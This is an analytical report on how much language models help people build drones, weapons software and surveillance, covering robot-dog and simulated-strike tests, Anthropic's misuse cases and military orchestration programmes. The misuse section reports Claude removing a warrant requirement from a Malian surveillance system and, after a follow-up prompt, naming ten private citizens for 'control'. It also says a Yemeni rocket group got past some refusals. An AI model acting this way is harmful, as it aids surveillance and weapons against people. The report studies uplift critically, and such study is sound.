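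Team Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the team without Claude finished six. On the tasks that both finished, Team Claude took about half as long. Much of its lead came from connecting to the robot dog, which can be done in several ways. The other team believed some incorrect advice online, rejected the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint, so the measured gap may be smaller than it would have been without their help.

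Claude was less useful on some of the later tasks. Once the other team had connected to the camera, it wrote its steering program faster than Team Claude did, although its program showed only occasional still pictures and Team Claude's showed live video. The other team was also quicker to write a program that tracked the dog's position. Team Claude had almost solved that problem in the same time, but its map was flipped, and it tried a different approach before returning to fix the error. Team Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects. At one point it told its dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to catch the dog and switch it off.

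With only two teams, the experiment is a single comparison. Even if Claude had made no difference, Team Claude would have had an even chance of being faster. In the first phase, when nobody used Claude, Team Claude was faster because it happened to get the only standalone controller, while the other team had to download an app. The participants also used Claude every day at work. Those who had to do without it said that this felt strange, and some felt their programming skills had become less sharp. They may have been slower than people who normally work without AI, and Ilie and colleagues expect a smaller gap among people who are less familiar with it.

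In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. It worked alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

| | Four tasks that both teams finished | The same four plus detecting the ball | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not finished | 1,136 |
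| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

Before the first experiment, the researchers had tested whether Opus 4.1, the model Team Claude used, could do the tasks alone. It couldn't, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot dog. Ten months later, the newer model took less than ten minutes to do what a team of four people using Opus 4.1 had done in three hours.

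The rerun shows that a person now needs hardly any skill to get this far with this robot. It doesn't measure how much Claude helped, because nobody repeated the tasks in 2026 without Claude.

Opus 4.7 still did not fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. After some practice, people steering by hand could bring the ball back by watching where it went and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers later wrote a program that fetched the ball without anyone steering. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and more supporting software.

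Anthropic has two interests in finding a large effect. It sells Claude, so an impressive result is good advertising, and it argues publicly that capable models need strong safeguards, which an alarming result would support. However, it published the failures along with the successes, and an outside group could easily repeat the experiment with a robot dog and some volunteers, preferably many more than eight.

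### When programming is only part of the job

The robot dog worked out of the box, but Matt Smith, a journalist with basic computer skills, also had to build his machine. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) is his account of trying to make an autonomous attack drone for a documentary, with advice from four chatbots and chalk in place of a weapon.

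In one day he produced software that recognised and followed one type of moving target. The drone itself took months, even though he hired several people who knew about drones and electronics. Wiring diagrams were wrong or did not exist, and early flights ended with the drone on its side. The chatbots' refusals delayed him far less than the wiring did. In late July the drone finally flew a mapped route by itself. It climbed hundreds of feet, came back to within a few feet of its starting point and hit the ground at full speed. The program had handled the drone's position on the map correctly but not its height.

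The flight that ended in the crash tested route-following, which consumer drones have done for years. After months of work with chatbots, Smith was still behind the baseline on that task. His account is a single case with no comparison, and because paid experts were also involved, it is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed. But the difference between one day and several months is large enough to be informative.

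Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, helps explain why the robot dog and the home-made drone turned out so differently. If programming takes up a share f of a project, and a language model makes the programming s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Opus 4.7 was about 38 times faster than the team without Claude. If programming takes 90 per cent of a project's time, that speedup makes the whole project about eight times faster. If programming takes 20 per cent, the project is only 1.24 times faster, and it would be only 1.25 times faster even if programming took no time at all. So a language model should help most when somebody already has a working machine that accepts programs, and much less when they have to build one.

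According to Digital Watch's *Scientists use AI to teach drones to program themselves*, Peter Burke, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, used several AI models to write a control centre that runs on the drone itself, in far less time than such a program usually takes. The control centre is the part of a drone that suits a language model best, and existing software still kept the drone level. Burke is an expert, so his project is evidence that a model can save a skilled person time, but it doesn't show that a beginner could do the same work.

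MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airman explores whether novice coders can develop AI programs* describes how an airman named Lynch, who had no coding skills, set out to make an application for his tactical team with functions that included target recognition and autonomous strikes. He worked mostly through the ordinary chat windows of three commercial chatbots. He also took several courses on AI during the project, so even a successful application would not have been due to the chatbots alone.

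Skilled people can sometimes do this kind of work quickly without a language model. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* reports on a drone that a scientist built within hours "for a game". It is unclear whether a language model helped. If not, an expert needs only a few hours without one, and a model that sped up the programming would save that person very little time. The possible gain is larger for someone who could not have written the software at all.

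### Programming a drone in a simulator

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a more direct test of weapons software. One half of the evaluation covers finding people from photographs and posts. In the drone half, five models had to write flight software for a simulated quadcopter. Four were Anthropic's own, and the fifth was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

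In the main test, the drone started in the air with a vehicle already marked as its target, and the software had to fly the drone into the vehicle. The model worked alone, and after each simulated launch it saw the result and could change its program before the next one. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches.

| Model | Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
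|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The models hit the vehicle much less often in harder settings. Objects along the road and changes of speed lowered Opus 5's hit rate from 47 to 30 per cent. When the vehicle was a dull colour that blended into its surroundings, Opus 5 hit it in 8 per cent of launches and the other models never did. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

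The figures for all nine settings depend on which settings Anthropic chose, and every model would have scored higher if more of them had been easy. Kimi K3's 1.6 per cent comes to about nine hits in 540 launches, nearly all of which must have been against the parked, brightly coloured vehicle. Small differences between models mean little, because the 12 launches in a trial share much of their code and each setting therefore provides only about five independent attempts.

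The score also combines the finished program's results with every earlier miss, so the final version might perform better than the table suggests. Anyone testing with real drones, though, might lose a drone with each miss.

Two other tests had similar results. In one, the software had to drop a load near a target. When the target was marked and stationary, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed nearly every drop within five metres, and Kimi K3 did so on 83 per cent of its flights. When the target weaved and the wind gusted, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 per cent of flights, Mythos 5 on 7 per cent and Mythos Preview on 4 per cent, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded. In the other test, the drone had to fly to a destination. Every model except Sonnet 5 could do this with an accurate satellite signal. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of flights, while Kimi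 K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, where the signal was false for much of the route.

Anthropic states that the tests used only simulation and do not measure uplift directly. The company still regards the results as a lower bound, because the models had no internet access, no ready-made solutions and no human partner to notice their mistakes. That is plausible for the software, but a real drone might do worse, because real machines have faults that a simulator leaves out, as Smith discovered.

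These simulated rates also can't be compared with the 70 to 80 per cent that Bondar's interviewees gave for Ukrainian drones with machine vision, because the simulated 80 per cent involved a bright car in an empty field rather than wartime conditions. The Ukrainian drones still affect the estimate of uplift, since an army that can buy finished guidance modules has little need for a chatbot to write its own. A group without suppliers or engineers could gain more, although Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to remain a constraint for many such groups.

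Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested some of this software on a real drone. Fifteen models first wrote programs for the five parts of Drone-Bench, the test of finding and following a person in an office. Claude Fable 5 did best, beating the baseline on every part except mapping the surroundings, which GPT-6 Astra has since passed. With Claude Fable 5's software, the real drone followed a person more closely than it did with Andon Labs' own program. But it could not get from one room to another, because the map showed a doorway where there was a wall, and the drone flew into the wall.

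The models were less reliable than their best results suggest. In ten simulations, Fable 5 reached the baseline at least once on four parts of the test, but its average score did so on only three. The models' average performance trailed their best runs by about six months of progress. For engineering help, the best run matters more than the average, because a person can keep the program that worked and copy it. A model directing a drone live has to succeed on each flight. The test was also fairly easy, with slow drones, one office and only a few people.

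NBC's reporting on AI-written drone software probably concerns the same test, Drone-Bench. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, a brief on the story, describes a cheap consumer drone that flies through doorways and around lamps as it follows someone by facial recognition. People built its programs with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The brief attributes the finding to "a new evaluation" of publicly available models. If that evaluation is Drone-Bench, the story is not a second piece of evidence.

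### People who used Claude to work on weapons

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes real cases of people using a model this way, which tests in an office or a simulator can't provide. It is based on activity that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) counts six weapons cases, with three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved designing weapons or writing software for them. The other two involved buying goods and collecting information about a foreign weapon.

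| Group | What it already had | Claude's part | How far it got | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket group in northern Yemen | Three weapons programmes and a rocket to fire | Wrote guidance software in place of human programmers | A test firing that appears to have failed | Engineering help |
| Drone-swarm developers in Russia | Experience of civilian and military freelance work | Wrote and tested the swarm's software | Simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards | Engineering help, for a swarm that another model would partly direct live |
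| Defence researcher in China | Links to military research institutions | Built about 16 modules of targeting software | Twelve versions, with simulated scenarios | Engineering help, for software connected to another model |
| Torpedo-defence developer in China | Apparent links to a defence manufacturer | Drafted a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages, and wrote parts of the software | Documents seeking approval | Engineering help |

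The Yemeni group used several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group's plans included a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Within hours of the rocket test, the group's members were asking Claude why the test had failed.

The group evidently relied on Claude, but that doesn't show how far it would have got without it. The software, the rocket or both could have caused the failure. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had its own simulation tools that ran offline, so, like the technician in the car park, it still had the software after losing access to the model.

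The Russian developers started in May 2026 and worked on a swarm of small explosive drones. Anthropic thinks they were a freelance team with ties to a regional university, not a state body. They said they had government funding, but Anthropic could not verify this. Their design included a small onboard language model to decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. The model could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision.

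Under this plan, a model that Anthropic could not cut off would direct the swarm live. But it would choose between only three behaviours, which an ordinary program could also do. The plan shows that these developers wanted a language model to make that choice, but not that it would choose better than a few fixed rules or that the swarm could fly.

The Chinese researcher's software analysed an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts. It ranked them by value and vulnerability, recommended which to suppress first and assigned jamming aircraft to them. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected a language model on an internal network so that it could use the software as a tool.

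This resembles the design in which an orchestrator sends structured calls, except that the functions calculate and rank targets rather than move anything. An officer could start the same calculations from a menu. Anthropic does not report any test of whether the connection saves time, or any use by an armed force.

A language model can also help people steal a narrow system instead of writing one. In another case in the same report, a Russian-speaking hacker used Claude throughout a spying campaign that targeted Ukrainian officials and drone companies. The hacker stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it worked. An estimate that counts only the code a model writes would leave out this kind of help.

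None of these groups resembles Smith. Anthropic reports that the people developing weapons already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Programming was probably a large share of their remaining work, so Amdahl's law predicts a large gain for them. They seem to have used Claude mainly to save labour, though the Yemeni group may also have lacked the programmers it needed.

The cases can't show how common such work is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, found them only among users of its own products, and may have missed people who hid their purpose better. Beginners might be rare among the cases because they give up or because the safeguards stop them early. The Next Web's article relies on the company's report for these cases, so it doesn't confirm them independently. Nobody outside the company can compare the conversations with what the groups built.

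### From writing programs to giving orders

Project Fetch contains one small example of live direction. A member of Team Claude made a controller that let people tell the robot dog in plain language to walk forward, walk backward or do push-ups. The team also had a controller that used laptop keys. Nobody timed the same people on both, which would have measured C − B, the gain from language over a menu. For orders as simple as "walk forward", a key is probably quicker.

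Models that write good software for making a drone follow a person can be poor at steering the drone themselves. In *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, an online discussion of Drone-Bench, someone asked whether the drone had to follow such a rigid sequence of steps. Another commenter, apparently one of the benchmark's developers, replied that they had also let models give commands such as "go forward 3m" one at a time. The drone then moved "way too slow to follow anyone", and the models chose their commands badly.

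*I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a hobby project in which Claude steers a drone using pictures from its camera. A request for the drone's status takes about a twentieth of a second there and back, so the radio link causes little of the delay. Most of the delay comes from running the model, which a program written in advance avoids.

In terms of the four conditions, engineering help mostly adds to B − A, the gain from ready-made functions. Opus 4.7 produced a steering program and a ball detector, and a person could start either one from a menu. Project Fetch, the simulated strikes and the weapons cases are therefore evidence that a language model makes machines easier to program, but very weak evidence that giving the machines orders in language adds anything further.

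Engineering help could still make live direction more useful later. If a model makes new functions easy to write, an orchestrator will have more of them to call, and typing a sentence may become quicker than searching a long menu, such as a list of SayCan's 551 skills.

Faster programming also makes the two kinds of help harder to separate. When a team needed several hours to write a function, it had to do so before the machine set out. If writing one takes only a few minutes, a user could ask for a new function while the machine waits. That wait would be acceptable for a robot dog standing in a warehouse, but a van moving at five metres a second would travel three kilometres in ten minutes.

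## Does a language model make it cheaper to find and track people?

A drone can follow a person only after somebody has worked out who that person is and roughly where to look. Finding this out about most people has taken more work than it was worth. Their posts, photographs and job histories are often public or for sale, but an analyst needs hours to read them and connect the ones that belong to the same person. Anthropic argues that the amount of work required protects people more than secrecy does.

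*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), calls the same protection "practical obscurity". Researchers have long known that a few facts can identify someone. A zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. But older methods needed tables of data, such as film ratings, or a skilled investigator. A language model can read ordinary posts, and Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each person they tried to identify. At $4 a search, someone with $10,000 can look for 2,500 people, compared with 50 if an analyst's search costs $200 (an invented figure).

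### Linking accounts to people

The people-finding half of Anthropic's September 2026 evaluation included 200 tasks. Each contained invented posts and messages from several platforms, set among fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. Mythos Preview did best at both. Kimi K3, the open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the evidence was noisier and the fictional people were more careful.

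A typical task contained about 37,000 words. Mythos Preview assessed one in about 11 minutes, while Anthropic estimates that a person would need 2.5 hours just to read it. That makes the model about 14 times faster, but nobody timed an analyst. An analyst would also need time to reach conclusions, which would widen the gap. However, someone has to check the model's answer. If that took half an hour, the whole job would take 41 minutes, less than four times faster than the estimated reading time alone. The invented posts were also repetitive and unnatural, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do with real people.

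Lermen and colleagues tested an AI agent with web access on the real accounts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers first removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6. The researchers think the model saves money but doesn't exceed human skill, because a good investigator would notice the same clues.

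These users had not tried to hide, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who had. In a harder test, the agent read partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, appeared to identify nine, and gave two other names that looked wrong. The researchers judged the matches themselves and could not fully verify them.

### Working out where someone is

Anthropic also asked models without search tools to work out where 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr were taken. It had no human results for these photographs, so it used human results from a 2024 study of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is.

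| Model or players | Median error | Photographs placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | Not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | Not given |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | Not given |

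The comparison with human players doesn't establish Anthropic's conclusion that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at working out where outdoor photographs were taken. The players saw different pictures, all taken from roads, and could look around and move through the scene, while the models had a single still photograph. The ranking of the models is more reliable because they all saw the same pictures. The models did about as well on photographs taken after their training ended, so they were probably not just remembering the answers.

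In another test, models read a week of real Twitter posts from 2010 by each of 1,697 users and estimated where each user lived. The models' median errors ranged from 20 to 31 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. Kimi K3's was 26 km, so keeping the best models away from a stalker would make little difference here. At least one model reliably placed 135 users, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of home. Most of those users had mentioned a specific place, and Anthropic attributes 23 of the 135 to luck. No people attempted the task, so the test can't show whether a model adds to what a person could do without one.

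An error of 20 km is far too large to send a drone to someone. Even with an error of one kilometre, there would be a lot left to search in a city. The tests also involved finding where someone had taken a photograph or used to live, not the person's current location. Anthropic leaves finding people in near-real time to future research.

### Governments that use models to watch people

Anthropic's threat report describes an independent consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and a language model can write a dossier on the user of any phone number. Claude removed the warrant requirement from that part of the system at the consultant's request.

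Claude only provided engineering help. A different model, running on local computers, writes the dossiers. Anthropic's ban therefore prevented the consultant from developing the system further with Claude, but the intelligence service could still use the system.

The best-known Chinese case is good evidence that a model drafted dossiers in bulk, but weak evidence of how many analysts it replaced. In its report's overview, Anthropic writes that a religious-affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. The detailed account describes one operator who ran "what was likely" an intelligence desk and used Claude to do a team's work, but it gives no earlier staff numbers and doesn't repeat the monthly figure. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* repeats the larger claim from Anthropic's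 report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The people in these dossiers ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Even so, with cheaper surveillance a government could watch the same religious and political groups as before but look into many more of their members.

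In another Chinese case, a city's cyber police unit had Claude query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. Claude was directing a narrow system live, though that system searches records rather than moving anything. In a linked case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on unrest, but after a further prompt it named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

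### Searching cameras in plain words

Cameras can follow people without a language model. Schneier on Security's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (2026) describes cameras zooming in on a woman walking her dog and following a man through a car park. The cameras come from Flock Safety, an American company that supplies police. Language is useful when an officer wants to find someone in recordings from many cameras.

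Verkada, another camera company, says its search uses a neural network trained to place matching pictures and descriptions close together and unrelated ones far apart. The software processes the video in advance. When a user types "person operating forklift", it retrieves the pictures that best match the words. This narrow system accepts plain language without having to reason about who the person is.

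404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that American police have already used Flock's cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people with descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned race. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes blocks on search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, so the blocks either came after the searches that mentioned race or failed to stop them. The article also describes a watch list that monitors part of a city until someone who fits a written description appears. The software displays a warning that AI makes mistakes, but officers have no real way to judge how often.

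Flock is also testing a tool called OS Investigate. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports that police can use it to search for people by their movements, without a name, a number plate or a crime. According to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*, WIRED journalists found these features by rebuilding the tool's interface from code on Flock's login page, but they could not use the tool itself to test how well it works.

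The Chinese camera maker Hikvision makes the largest claim about speed. It says in Security World Market's *First AI NVR powered by large scale language and video models* that its search cuts 45 minutes of watching video to under ten seconds. That is at least 270 times faster, but most of the gain may come from being able to search the video at all. An officer who could use a menu to filter the same video by clothing colour and time might need only a minute.

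IPVM, a research group that tests surveillance equipment, found in *The Impact of Generative AI On Video Surveillance* (2025) that generative AI had made searching and filtering easier but had barely changed how accurately cameras detect people and vehicles. When IPVM tested face recognition from eight companies in 2023, accuracy often fell short of the advertised 99 per cent and varied widely between products, according to Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions*. The products may have improved since then.

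Even a small error rate produces many false alerts in a large crowd. If a camera checks 10,000 passers-by for one wanted person and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it gives about 100 false alerts for every true one. If searches are faster, officers can run more of them at the same error rate, so more innocent people may have to explain themselves unless somebody checks each match.

### Searching and reasoning

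Querying a camera database in plain words uses a language model to direct a narrow system, whereas working out who someone is from scattered clues requires reasoning. Lermen and colleagues measured direction and reasoning separately when they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One method had a language model summarise what people had written and chose the account with the most similar summary. A second method added models that compared the most likely accounts and judged whether any was a match.

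The researchers set each method's confidence threshold so that 99 per cent of its answers were correct. Similarity alone then found 4.4 per cent of the accounts, and adding reasoning raised this to 45.1 per cent. When one answer in ten could be wrong, similarity alone found 26.3 per cent and adding reasoning raised this to 54.2 per cent. An older matching method found 0.1 per cent in both cases. Reasoning therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain when a searcher needs to be almost certain, but only about half when the searcher can tolerate some mistakes. It helps partly by screening out doubtful matches. All of these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would perform in practice, because every profile in the test had a matching account.

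Searching for someone across cameras depends more on the narrow tools than on the language model's planning. According to *Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback* (2026), most text search for people treats the description as complete and doesn't decide what to ask next. In *ARGOS* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues let a language model question a simulated witness and search records from 16 cameras in a factory or on a campus. One tool ruled out anyone who could not have travelled between two sightings in the time available. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found the right person far less often without this tool. When the researchers removed the model's planning instead, the system did almost as well but needed twice as many steps. Planning mattered much more when the witness gave only a general area.

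| Task | What the researchers removed | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a profile to an account, at 99% precision (Lermen and colleagues) | Reasoning about likely matches | 4.4% | 45.1% |
| Find a person from two timed sightings (Kim and colleagues) | Narrow timing tool | 31.0% | 80.6% |
| The same | Model's planning | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Find a person seen in a general area (Kim and colleagues) | Narrow location tool | 40.7% | 74.5% |
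| The same | Model's planning | 47.6% | 74.5% |

Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on a simpler task, in which it read a witness's description, picked out details such as clothing colour and found the right person 81 per cent of the time. When the software received the correct details directly, it found the right person every time. This suggests that an officer who understood the witness and ticked the right boxes in a menu could do better than the model. People had already labelled everyone's appearance in these records, so the test left out the mistakes a real camera system would make.

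It is harder to tell what causes the gains in locating photographs. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with specialised systems on another set of Flickr photographs. GeoRanker, the best specialised system, placed 25 per cent of the photographs within a kilometre of their true location when its database held other pictures by the same photographers, and 12 per cent when it didn't. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used no database, placed 24 per cent. A general model is therefore the greater threat to someone who has never posted a picture with a known location, while a specialised system can do better against someone who has posted many. But Gemini's advantage may not come from reasoning. Anthropic attributes the lead of its own best models mainly to better visual perception and knowledge of the world.

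A stalker can use a model to reason about someone's public posts for a few dollars, but usually can't search a city's cameras. A police force or intelligence service can do both. It can use a model to work out a person's name, then search its cameras to find where that person is now.

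## What changes when armed forces give orders to machines through a language model?

Armed forces already have drones, trained operators and engineers, so they gain little from a language model that lets a beginner fly a drone. They want one person to direct more machines and officers to choose targets faster. The United States has programmes for both. It has not yet published results from its contest for controlling drone swarms, but its main targeting software included a language model during the war with Iran in 2026.

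### A contest to replace menus with speech

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with up to $100 million in prizes. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains that commanders can't spare a soldier for every drone, which is how Ukrainian units operate. Competitors must therefore supply software that turns speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of drones, boats and ground vehicles. According to NextGen Defense, the software must fit existing vehicles with little modification and work without satellite positioning or remote servers.

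Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the warfare group, wants troops to give orders "through plain language" and not "by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He is asking to replace condition B, the fixed menu, with C or D. Nobody appears to have measured whether language works better than a menu with the same functions. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" would fit easily on a menu, because the operator would select five craft and a standard diagonal formation. The other order is for the craft to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A menu for such orders would need boxes for the priority, the condition and the line, so saying a sentence might well be quicker.

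The contest runs in stages called sprints, which were to get harder over about six months. Selected companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days. A company that fails a sprint drops out, and one that performs well can move straight to a further contract. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A Navy SEAL involved in the work said it would reduce operators' workload, but the announcement has no figures for workload, errors or the number of vehicles one person directed.

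### The companies and their conditions

OpenAI's reported role nearly fits the assumption that a model only translates. The company joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected for the contest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets.

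That limit is hard to keep. To translate the Line Bravo order, a model has to turn "threat" into something a machine can check, such as any vehicle, any armed vehicle or any vehicle on a list. Its choice affects what the swarm reacts to, even if the model has no formal authority over targets. Designers could avoid this by letting the model pick only from categories that an officer has already defined, but the system would then work much more like a menu.

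Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

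CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes that dispute. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to agree to this or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic's bid suggests that it did not think translating a commander's orders for a swarm would violate either restriction.

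Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), though her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

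In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's plan to replace Claude. A month later, Palantir's technology chief said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir makes the software that had used Claude, so it has a commercial interest in a smooth replacement. If he is right, a developer's refusal delayed a government by about seven months at most. That delay depended on the classified networks, where installing a new model takes a lot of work.

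### A truck in California

The most detailed public example of live direction comes from Scout AI, a Californian start-up founded in 2024. In February 2026 it released a film of its orchestrator, Fury, directing a ground vehicle and several drones. TechEBlog's *Scout AI Fury Agentic Battlefield* describes how a commander gives Fury a goal in ordinary language, such as sending the vehicle to a place and launching drones to strike a particular target. Scout AI (2026) says Fury then writes a plan, submits it to the commander for approval, gives each machine its task and changes the plan as the situation develops.

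The target was an unarmed truck. The ground vehicle drove to its position and launched the drones. When one found the truck, Fury redirected the others. One drone flew into the truck and detonated an explosive charge. Another watched and produced a report, according to NextGen Defense.

Scout AI writes that a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot, drawing on WIRED's reporting, writes that the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention". Both can be true if the commander approved the plan before the machines set off and nobody stepped in afterwards. But people who debate autonomous weapons often use "in the loop" to mean that a person must approve each attack, and neither account mentions anyone approving the strike after the drone had found the truck.

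A person who approves an order at the planning stage approves only a description of the target. If someone approves "photograph the white van" before an inspection drone takes off, the drone's software still selects which vehicle to photograph. If they instead approve the drone's picture of a specific vehicle, they make that choice themselves. The difference hardly matters for a photograph, but in a strike, a person who approved only the description has no chance to notice that the software selected the wrong vehicle.

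Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and list of functions, then sends the vehicle structured calls, leaving the flight controllers and driving software unchanged. TechSpot reports that the planning model has more than 100 billion parameters and passes tasks to smaller models, of about 10 billion parameters, that run on the vehicles. Flaherty's *Swarm control* calls Fury a vision-language-action model, but because Fury sends structured calls, at least its top layer works as an orchestrator.

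If Fury can read a manual and connect itself to a new vehicle, engineers no longer have to write that connection by hand. For an army with drones from many makers, this could be worth more than spoken orders. It is a gain in packaging functions (B − A). The commander could have started the same mission by marking an area and a type of target on a map.

One successful demonstration doesn't show how often a system works. A system that works only 5 per cent of the time can still succeed on its first attempt, and a company can choose which attempt to publish. Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development.

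The Pentagon had filmed a similar strike in January, in an experiment called Swarm Forge. One lead drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks almost at once. The video's narrator said the lead drone would identify the targets, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single operator had designated them. The strike as Auterion described it would not require a language model.

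### Language models inside Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System is software for finding and choosing targets, built mainly by the data company Palantir. Computer vision marks possible targets in satellite and drone images with yellow boxes. An officer clicks on a box, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. Maven also has a language model, but it doesn't fly drones or steer missiles. Without it, Maven would be condition B, because the steps above use narrow systems and a graphical interface.

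CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, reports that Palantir connects the language model through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool lets officers ask questions about documents they have uploaded, another provides assistants with access to military information, and a third lets users build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, propose courses of action and find patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections. Interpreting intentions takes general reasoning, but answering a question about a document may take very little.

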